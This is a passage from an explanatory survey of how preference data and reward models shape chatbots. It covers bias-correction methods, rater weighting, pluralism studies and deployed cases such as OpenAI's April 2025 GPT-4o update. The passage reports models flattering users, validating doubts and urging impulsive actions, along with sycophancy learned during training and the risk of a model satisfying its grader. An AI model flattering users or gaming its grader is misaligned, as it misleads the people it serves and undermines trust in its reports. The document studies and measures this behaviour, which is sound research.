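| Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
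| Filtering with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, with the labels of rejected pairs swapped and added back | 83.0 |

Human guidance made most of the difference, but its effect depended on how the annotators worked. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 3.2 with search engines, language models and full instructions. For pairs like these, about three-quarters of which have a fairly objective answer, giving a few raters better tools and instructions helped more than just asking them which answer they preferred.

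The filter did not remove every bias. Smaller models trained on the same 26 million pairs still relied heavily on style, and the smallest scored 90.3% on Easy but only 54.8% on Hard. Fein and colleagues' audit of persistent biases also included models from this series. The labels extend the judgement of fewer than 20 people to millions of comparisons, over 95% of them in English, so the process does not make the feedback more representative.

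Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tuned policies from Llama 3.1 8B. The one trained against their 8B reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained against a larger, earlier Skywork model. This shows that the filtered data improved the policy's answers overall, but not whether it reduced any particular bias.

### Correcting a finished reward model

A developer can also correct the reward model's scores without changing the data or the training. The simplest method, *post-hoc calibration*, is to estimate how scores change with a feature such as length and subtract that part. Suppose scores rise by 0.2 for every 100 words. A 400-word answer that scores 1.5 drops to 0.7, while a 150-word answer that scores 1.2 drops to 0.9 and now ranks higher. This takes almost no computation and no human labels, but it also removes any extra reward that longer answers deserve.

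*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the calculation inside the reward model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of separate features, many of which people can interpret. The researchers generated 500 pairs of answers that differed only in Markdown formatting and looked for features that were consistently more active in the formatted version. They then set the ten strongest of these features to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

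Across six Llama-based reward models, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points, while Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal by 1.0. A cruder correction, which subtracted the average difference in activity between formatted and plain answers, raised one model's Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5% but reduced its Easy accuracy to 20.8% and its Normal accuracy to 54.0%. Hard accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of success, because this model merely preferred plain text and had learned nothing about quality.

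Wang and colleagues compared patterning with SteerRM on reward models that share a base model. Patterning used the weights computed on Gemma 2 9B. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Base model and method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, patterning | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SteerRM | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, patterning | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
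| Llama 3.1 8B, SteerRM | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |

Retraining with weights improved Hard accuracy more than SteerRM did on Gemma but less on Llama, where the weights came from a different model family. SteerRM had the better overall score on both and required far less computation. However, it needs an existing sparse autoencoder for the base model, and its users must know which feature to look for. The researchers tested it on formatting and, on one model, politeness, both of which are easy to spot in the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies a similar correction to five style biases, including length and exclamation marks.

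**BiasReducer.** Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit only the last step of the reward model, which turns its internal description of an answer, a list of numbers *h*, into a score:

$$r = w^{\top}h+b.$$

For each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, they find the direction *C* in which *h* tends to move as the attribute increases. They then remove part of the weight that the score gives to that direction:

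$$w' = w-\lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C.$$

With λ at 1, moving *h* along *C* no longer changes the score. The researchers choose λ for each attribute so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs falls by no more than a fixed amount. For a new dataset, the method selects the edits for the attributes that most affect the reward model's scores on that dataset, without using preference labels.

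Across five reward models, these edits raised average accuracy on the Hard split from 52.5% to 60.8%. Further training with the method from *RRM*, which borrows answers from other prompts, reached 56.8%, and further training on rewritten answers reached 54.5%. The edits also beat both kinds of retraining on average on two other bias benchmarks. However, both kinds of retraining started from finished reward models, which may work less well than training on corrected data from the start. Overcorrecting for style can also raise the Hard score, because that split contains only pairs in which style favours the wrong answer.

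The better evidence comes from policies. Liu, Miao and colleagues used an edited reward model for best-of-N and for tuning. A separate language model judged the resulting answers to be less padded and less sycophantic, with about the same quality. On this evidence, an edit can match or beat a modest amount of retraining when the unwanted attribute is known and has its own direction inside the model. An edit can't supply a judgement that the reward model never learned, such as which of a user's claims are false.

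## Retraining experiments: changing who rates and which answers they compare

Weights based on the features of answers don't change the raters' judgements. If the raters differ from the people the model is meant to serve, a developer has to change whose choices count, by reweighting the raters, recruiting others or treating each group separately. The choices also depend on which answers raters are shown, since they can't choose one they aren't offered.

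### Weighting raters to match a population

Survey researchers routinely correct unrepresentative samples with *post-stratification*. They divide respondents into groups and give each member of group *s* the weight

$$w_s=\frac{P_s}{S_s},$$

where *P*ₛ is the group's share of the target population and *S*ₛ is its share of the sample. Suppose 800 raters from group A and 200 from group B each supply one rating, and the target population is split evenly. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B. If 70% of A's raters and 20% of B's prefer the first of two answers, that answer wins 60% of the unweighted comparisons but only 45% of the weighted ones. The best-fitting score gap goes from 0.41 in its favour to 0.20 against it.

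The correction costs precision. The usual survey formula for the effective number of ratings gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{800\times 0.625^2+200\times 2.5^2}=640,$$

so the 1,000 ratings carry about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. If B had only 20 of the 1,000 raters, each would need a weight of 25, and the effective number would fall to about 78. One careless rater from B would then count as much as 49 raters from A. A group with no raters at all can't be helped by any weight.

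*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training data. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), rescales the weights, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each rating that many times. In the example, multiplying by 1.6 turns the weights into 1 and 4, so each of B's ratings appears four times. The copies add no information, so the effective number stays at 640.

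The researchers tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. They used the real labels to simulate a population split equally between lenient and strict raters, whose likelihood of calling a tweet offensive differed from the original raters' by 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative dataset had six labels of each type per tweet. An unbalanced one had six lenient labels and three strict ones, and PAIR corrected the imbalance by counting the strict labels twice. They then trained a small text classifier on each version.

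For offensive language, the unbalanced labels made the classifier's probabilities worse estimates of how many people had found a tweet offensive, and the error grew with the difference between the two types. PAIR reduced the error to about the level seen with representative data. All versions were about equally accurate on the yes-or-no question. PAIR did not improve the hate speech results overall, probably because only about a sixth of those labels were positive, but there were signs of improvement on tweets that people disagreed about.

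Better probabilities would matter for a reward model even without better accuracy, because tuning depends on the size of the score gap as well as on which answer scores higher. However, the simulation suited the method unusually well. The simulated people differed only by group, and the researchers knew each group's exact share. Each tweet also had several labels, which often conflicted, so the classifier couldn't fit them all by memorising. Most preference pairs have only one rater, and the weights may have little effect on a large reward model that fits every pair.

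### Tuning on one group's ratings

Weighting only makes a difference if the groups rate differently and training passes that difference on to the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both steps in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 participants in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Everyone's prompts and answers came from the same set of 1,761, all related to gender, so the groups were rating the same subject.

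Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself.

The researchers then tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They also tuned models on everyone's toxicity ratings, processed in different ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the tuned models' answers. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

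| Change in the feedback | Effect on the tuned models |
|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative raters | Emotional awareness +4.9 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness +4.6 |
| Female instead of male raters | Toxicity −3.5 |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity −8.4 |
| Five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no label | Toxicity −4.4 |

The rating scale mattered about as much as the choice of group, and the treatment of disagreement mattered about twice as much. Averaging the ratings of each answer did nearly as well as keeping them all, while majority voting did worse. Both methods leave one label per answer, so the number of labels is probably not why majority voting did worse. A majority vote ignores how far the other raters disagreed, which an average partly reflects. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed worked worst, but it also left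 little data, because raters disagreed about 85% of the time.

A higher score for emotional awareness doesn't necessarily mean that a group gave better feedback. Conservative and Black raters had rated the same answers more generously, and training on generous ratings may change a model less. GPT-4o-mini's scoring may also be closer to how liberal or White raters judge emotional awareness. The scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but the experts may judge it that way too.

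Ali and colleagues tuned these models directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. Their results show that a group's judgements can affect a finished model's behaviour, but not how much a reward model's scores would change or how much further the groups' models would diverge under stronger optimisation.

### When one group outnumbers another

Suppose two groups compare the same pair, and the shorter answer appeals to 20% of the majority and 80% of the minority. If the minority supplies a tenth of the raters, the short answer wins 26% of the pooled comparisons. That is 6 points from the majority's own rate and 54 points from the minority's. In general, with two groups *u* and *v*,

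$$|p_{\text{pooled}}-p_u|=(1-\eta_u)\,|p_u-p_v|,$$

where η*ᵤ* is group *u*'s share of the raters. With equal numbers, the pooled rate is 50%, which is 30 points from each group's own rate. The two errors always add up to 60 points, so balancing the raters divides the error more evenly but does not reduce the total.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) develop this into what they call an impossibility result in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a policy tuned on one pooled reward model falls short of a distinctive group's own best policy by at least a minimum amount. This minimum rises as the group's share of the raters shrinks and as its preferences become more unusual.

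To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4 play raters with two different sets of preferences and trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' choices. The first two columns of results in the table give the reward model's accuracy on each group's choices in one dataset. The last two give the tuned policy's win rate against the untuned model, averaged over three datasets, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences.

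| Majority to minority raters | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Equal numbers | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Replacing a 10-to-1 majority of raters with equal numbers from each group raised the reward model's accuracy for the minority by 28 points and lowered it for the majority by about 5. The policy also improved for the minority and barely changed for the majority. This is direct evidence that rebalancing raters can repair a reward model, though real people would probably follow their supposed group's preferences less consistently than GPT-4 did. Most of the minority's loss in accuracy was already present at 2 to 1, so even a moderate imbalance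 can be harmful.

**Protecting the worst-off group.** The remedy in the last row starts by sorting raters into groups without asking who they are. It begins with two reward models and assigns each rater to the one that better predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its own raters and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This sorted all 60 training raters correctly by the fourth round. During tuning, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group whose reward model gives the policy the lowest average score and updates the policy to raise that score.

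In a smaller test, 80% of the simulated preferences were for positive film reviews and 20% were for short ones. A policy tuned on a pooled reward model wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the MaxMin policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. One model could satisfy both groups because their preferences were compatible. When preferences conflict, the method can only change who has to compromise, and comparisons alone still can't establish which group is worst off.

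MaxMin-RLHF scored about 4 points higher for the minority and 1 point higher for the majority than pooled training on equal numbers from each group, but the test used only 50 prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained MaxMin-RLHF on equal numbers too, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method could make up for a shortage of minority raters.

**Weighting the group with the highest loss.** Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adjust the weights during training instead. In simplified form, each update changes the weight α of group *g* to

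$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h \alpha_h\,e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where *L*ₘ for any group *m* is its current loss and η sets the step size. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.7, a step size of 1 changes their weights to 43% and 57%. Post-stratification would leave two groups alone if their sizes already matched the target, even if the model predicted one group's choices much less well.

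The researchers tested the method on survey questions by training the language model Gemma 2B to prefer the most popular answer in each of five countries. The method reduced the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, the two that needed extra weight were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a method that only gave more weight to countries with less data would have reduced Japan's influence.

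As Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge, the method has little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. It may also give extra weight to the wrong group. A group's loss can be high because its raters choose inconsistently, and more weight won't make random choices easier to predict.

These methods need different information about raters. Post-stratification needs each rater's traits and reliable population figures for those traits. Group robust optimisation needs a group label on every comparison but no population figures. It also adds the label to the prompt, so the finished model needs each user's group as input. MaxMin-RLHF needs no demographic information, but it needs a record of which choices came from the same person, and the developer must choose how many groups to look for.

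### Answers that raters never see

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) report a large study of whether language models offer enough variety for people's preferences to show. They introduce it with the example of a bereaved person who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers in a comparison are secular, a religious rater can only choose the least unsuitable, and giving that rater more weight won't reveal what they wanted.

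The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with public speaking or a wedding toast, and chose among four short answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the other three varied along a scale of values, with one at each end and one in between.

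For 70% of the requests, the researchers used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

People's choices varied widely on both scales in every country. The 21 language models that answered the same requests in English varied much less, and nearly all leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score of any model on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

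The 41% describes only the values people favoured when they passed over the default Llama answer, so it does not mean that 59% of people dislike what language models write. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the US and 35% of the time in India. It may have appealed to them because it was not written to express a particular value.

The lack of variety still matters for collecting preferences, because developers usually draw the answers in a comparison independently. When the researchers drew four answers this way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a developer would need 23 draws for a 60% chance of getting at least one traditional answer.

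The researchers reached 60% with only four answers by having one model write them all together and asking for responses that "represent diverse values". Because the earlier answers are in the model's context, it can make the next one different. The researchers call this method *negatively correlated sampling*. It also raised the figure for survival values to 53%.

**Retraining on PRISM's prompts.** Zhang and colleagues tested whether PRISM had varied enough answers as well as diverse raters. They took about 6,000 opening prompts from the dataset and prepared three sets of answers. The first contained PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the second contained answers sampled independently from a single Llama model, and the third contained deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model.

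They replaced PRISM's raters with a GPT-4o judge that always chose answers by the same value, for example by picking the most traditional one. Because the criterion was fixed, how much a model could learn would depend on the quality of the answers. The researchers then tuned Llama models on the judge's choices and had the judge compare the tuned models with the untuned ones. The table gives win rates (50% means no change) for the 8-billion-parameter model after direct preference optimisation.

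| Value the judge looked for | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Models learned every value better from one model's varied answers than from the answers of PRISM's 21 models. The varied answers also worked better in most other combinations of training method and model size, though the gains were usually smaller when the model only saw examples in its prompt. Models did learn something about traditional and survival values from PRISM's answers, so the researchers' phrase "cannot learn" is a little strong.

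The experiment tested whether a model can learn a consistent preference from a set of answers, not what PRISM's actual raters would have chosen. Zhang and colleagues also did not train a separate reward model on the comparisons. They are more confident that ordinary sampling fails than that their alternative works, because they tested only two scales of values.

The Borda-count proof also doesn't cover deliberately varied answers, because it assumes independent draws. Even a reward model that has learned what religious users prefer can reward only the answers that the policy writes. If a best-of-4 system has a traditional answer among its four candidates 15% of the time, it can return one at most 15% of the time.

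The researchers used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten annotators compared the same answers, so a developer can see how their opinions divide.

Recruiting the annotators was difficult. They were meant to match each country's generative AI users, not its whole population, on age, gender, ethnicity and education. Invitations went to a suitable mix of people, but some groups took part at higher rates than others. Annotators over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Everyone needed some English to follow the instructions, which probably made it harder to find less educated annotators outside the US.

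After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people that was roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, leaving out nearly two-fifths of the annotators. They had also hoped to balance education but could not, and they warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

### A different model for each person

Developers can also stop looking for one model that suits everyone. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalised tuning with 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM two years earlier. Each participant talked with four models without knowing which was which:

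- Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it
- the same model tuned on the pooled PRISM ratings
- the same model tuned on those ratings with a personal code for each participant, made up of ten learned vectors that the system places before the prompt
- a Llama model with a written description of the participant in its instructions

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the released one and the personalised model 5.8 points above it. Pooled feedback therefore provided about three-quarters of the personalised model's gain. The model with a written description scored 3.6 points below the released one.

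Perhaps people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. But Kirk and colleagues point out that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised, because people ask different questions and the model can learn what those who ask each kind of question tend to prefer. The experiment also had no model tuned on the same number of ratings from a narrow group, so it can't show how much of the pooled model's success came from the diversity of PRISM's raters.

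Tuning made the models' answers longer and raised their sycophancy by about half a point on a ten-point scale. With each additional 100 characters in a model's first answer, the odds that participants chose it rose by 57%. Participants also rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Raters from many countries can still share a taste for flattery, and giving each person their own model does not remove it.

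The personalised model kept a clear advantage over the released one after the adjustment for length, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. Some of the benefit of personalisation therefore seems real, but it was small and required previous ratings from each user.

### Demographic groups as proxies for values

Matching raters to a population by country, gender or ethnicity assumes that these traits are related to what people want, but the relationship is often weak. In the YouGov survey, preferences varied much more within each country than between countries, perhaps because the requests were about everyday matters rather than politics. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity among members of the same group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

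In PRISM-X, models that knew only a participant's demographic details had an average rating of 52, compared with 59 for models that also had a summary of the person's stated preferences and past choices. The model with learned personal codes averaged 65. Part of the difference comes from length, since the models with written descriptions gave shorter answers.

But a trait that predicts individual choices poorly can still affect the average. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B prefer a certain answer. Knowing a rater's group raises the chance of guessing their choice correctly from 50% to only 60%. Yet in a pool of 800 A raters and 200 B raters, 56% would prefer that answer, compared with 50% in an evenly weighted pool. Tuning would amplify that difference. And on Coyne's authority account, a group has a claim to be included even if its members choose the same answers as everyone else.

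A more serious problem is that balancing some traits can leave others badly skewed. In Community Alignment's balanced US subset, 34% of annotators describe themselves as left-leaning and 15% as right-leaning. The figures for the full US sample were 33% and 17%, so balancing age, gender and ethnicity made the political skew slightly worse. Eckman and colleagues stress that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used are related to the ratings. They advise developers to find out which traits matter for a task before collecting the data.

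Grouping raters by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids demographic labels, but no census records how many people belong to each group. A representative survey could supply those figures. A developer could show its raters the same requests and answers YouGov used, then weight the raters so that their combined choices match the public's. This would directly target the values those requests bring out, but the weighted raters could still differ from the public on other subjects.

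## Cases from deployed systems

Few retraining experiments track how a change in the feedback affects a released product. Deployed systems show what happens when hundreds of millions of people talk to a model, including problems that the developer's tests didn't cover. They are weaker evidence about causes than experiments are, because companies change many parts of training at once and publish only some of the details. Outsiders can't rerun the training with one part left out.

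### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

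OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, dated 2 May, is more detailed. OpenAI tunes its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the new signal probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

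The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a comparison between versions trained with and without the clicks. Shapira and colleagues consider the episode consistent with amplification of agreement bias but say such accounts leave the mechanism unresolved.

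A new signal can cancel the effect of an old one, as a small example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering answers 0.3 lower than frank ones, while the click signal scores them 0.5 higher. The base model flatters 30% of the time, the optimisation pressure is 10, and the developer gives the two signals weights that add up to one. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its signal weights.

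| Signals used | Combined reward for flattery | Flattery after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −0.30 | 2% |
| Half primary, half clicks | +0.10 | 54% |
| Half primary, half clicks with no tilt | −0.15 | 9% |

In the last row, the developer has completely removed the tilt from the clicks. The policy still flatters about four times as often as it did with the primary signal alone, because the neutral clicks reduce the weight on the signal that discouraged flattery.

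None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update.

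Most of the changes OpenAI announced concern testing and release decisions. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase, though its volunteers would also be self-selected. On the feedback itself, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and explore "broader, democratic feedback" on the model's default behaviour.

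### Would better-balanced feedback have prevented it?

Clicks come from a very large number of users, but those users choose when to click. Suppose 1,000 users get a flattering answer that pleases half of them and annoys the other half. If 4% of the pleased users click thumbs-up and 1% of the annoyed users click thumbs-down, the answer gets 20 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80%. With a million users, the rate would still be 80%. The developer could correct this by counting each thumbs-down four times, but it would first have to learn how often each kind of user clicks, which means surveying some users who don't click.

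But self-selection is probably not the whole explanation. OpenAI's A/B tests track side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as well as clicks, and the usage data includes people who never click. If those other measures also looked good, which OpenAI's account suggests but does not state, a representative sample of users might well have approved of the update too. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants from 52 countries also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations.

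Users were also rating answers to their own messages, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect agreement bias to be strongest. Someone who asks about a business plan may be pleased with an encouraging answer and learn only months later that the plan was bad. Feedback on long-term satisfaction could catch some of these cases. It would be less likely to catch an answer that agrees with a harmless myth, since the user may never find out that the answer was wrong.

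Balancing the content of the feedback would have been more promising than balancing which users gave it. Comparisons in which a frank answer beats a flattering one would have counteracted the clicks, but someone would have had to recognise the flattery and label it as worse. OpenAI apparently already had a signal that counteracted the clicks, so it might have avoided much of the problem by giving the clicks less weight. Without a rerun of the training, nobody outside the company can tell how much either change would have helped.

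There is also some doubt about how much sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The table gives average sycophancy scores for the three models, calculated from the paper's results. The second column of figures is for the versions that had learned to follow instructions from example answers, before any preference training.

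| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validating and indulging the user in personal matters | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase in the last two rows came before preference training, which raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test. In OLMo 3, agreement with opinions rose by another 11.7 points after preference training, during a stage that uses no human preferences and rewards answers a program can check. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers need to address sycophancy from the earliest stages.

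These results explain why most chatbots are somewhat sycophantic better than they explain the GPT-4o episode, which was a sudden change between two versions of a model that had already been through all of these stages. None of the three small models learned from a live stream of users' clicks. Still, even perfect feedback in April 2025 would probably have left GPT-4o with whatever sycophancy it had picked up earlier.

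### Rewarding a low sycophancy score

For its next major model, OpenAI changed the reward more directly. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave each of the model's answers in conversations resembling real use a sycophancy score, and used the score as a reward signal in training. This resembles the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose, though OpenAI's score isn't limited to false beliefs.

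On a fixed set of test prompts, the most recent version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), compared with 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

These are large improvements, and they are more convincing than a benchmark score because they were measured on real traffic. If OpenAI assigned users to the two models at random, as A/B tests normally do, the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 caused the fall. But GPT-5 is a different model with different training data, so the test can't show how much of the fall came from the new reward. OpenAI's description of the method also leaves out whether people or a model assigned the scores, and whether the same grader produced the test results. If one grader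 did both, the model may partly have learned to satisfy that grader. The A/B figures are also relative, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to help ChatGPT recognise and respond to distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports 65 to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. The experts were useful for their knowledge, so they did not have to resemble ChatGPT's users. However, the update concerned distress rather than agreement, and the experts may have written guidelines rather than compared answers.

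### Political even-handedness

Companies have used similar methods to address political bias. They have had a commercial reason to publish the results because a US executive order in July 2025 barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with five versions of each question ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5's reasoning model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it (a political form of agreement bias), giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

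OpenAI tested its models for political bias on a scale from 0 to 1, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. The earlier models' worst scores were only 0.107 and 0.138, so the improvement amounts to a few hundredths. Strongly worded liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI does not credit the improvement to any particular change in training. One of the models it tested was also the grader.

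OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show any sign of political bias. This percentage is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If one answer in 500 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 5% of the political ones.

Anthropic relies more openly on written standards. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes *character training*, in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that fit a list of traits written by the company. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic has used such traits since early 2024, and it also puts instructions about even-handedness in Claude's system prompt. In a 2026 post on election safeguards, it again describes character training as the way it builds even-handedness into the model.

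With this approach, the makeup of a rater pool matters less because the company has already decided what counts as a good answer. But the choice of traits can also cause problems. Another trait on Anthropic's list is presenting objective data rather than pushing people to challenge their perspectives. This could make political answers less preachy, but a model that applied it too broadly might also become less willing to correct a user's false belief. Anthropic's test of political bias would not necessarily detect that.

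The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposing political positions, for instance with essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader, checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
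| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

These scores compare finished products, so they can't show what character training achieved. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, and the Claude models had instructions about it. To isolate the effect of the training, the company would have to compare two copies of a model, one trained with the traits and one without, under the same system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a rough before-and-after comparison, in which the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5. But the newer model also improved at coding, mathematics and much else, so more than one part of its training had probably changed.

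**AI graders.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar evaluation, human graders agreed with each other on only 85%. The AI graders are more consistent, but that could be because they share a political lean. They can also make errors that a person would notice. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

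Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular language models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. User perception is a different standard from Anthropic's paired prompts, since a model could treat both sides equally and still sound partisan to its users. A company that wanted to meet both would need people from across the political spectrum, at least to check the results.

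### When raters use AI

Companies still employ many human raters. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. They summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several possible answers. One aim of their instructions is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors judge answers to other people's prompts by OpenAI's rules, which avoids two weaknesses of users' clicks.

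A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that some contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for letting AI do some of the work. He relied on internal documents and interviews with three unnamed contractors. Some of the projects have more than 10,000 contractors. One person told him that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", and another admitted to using AI and showed him what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

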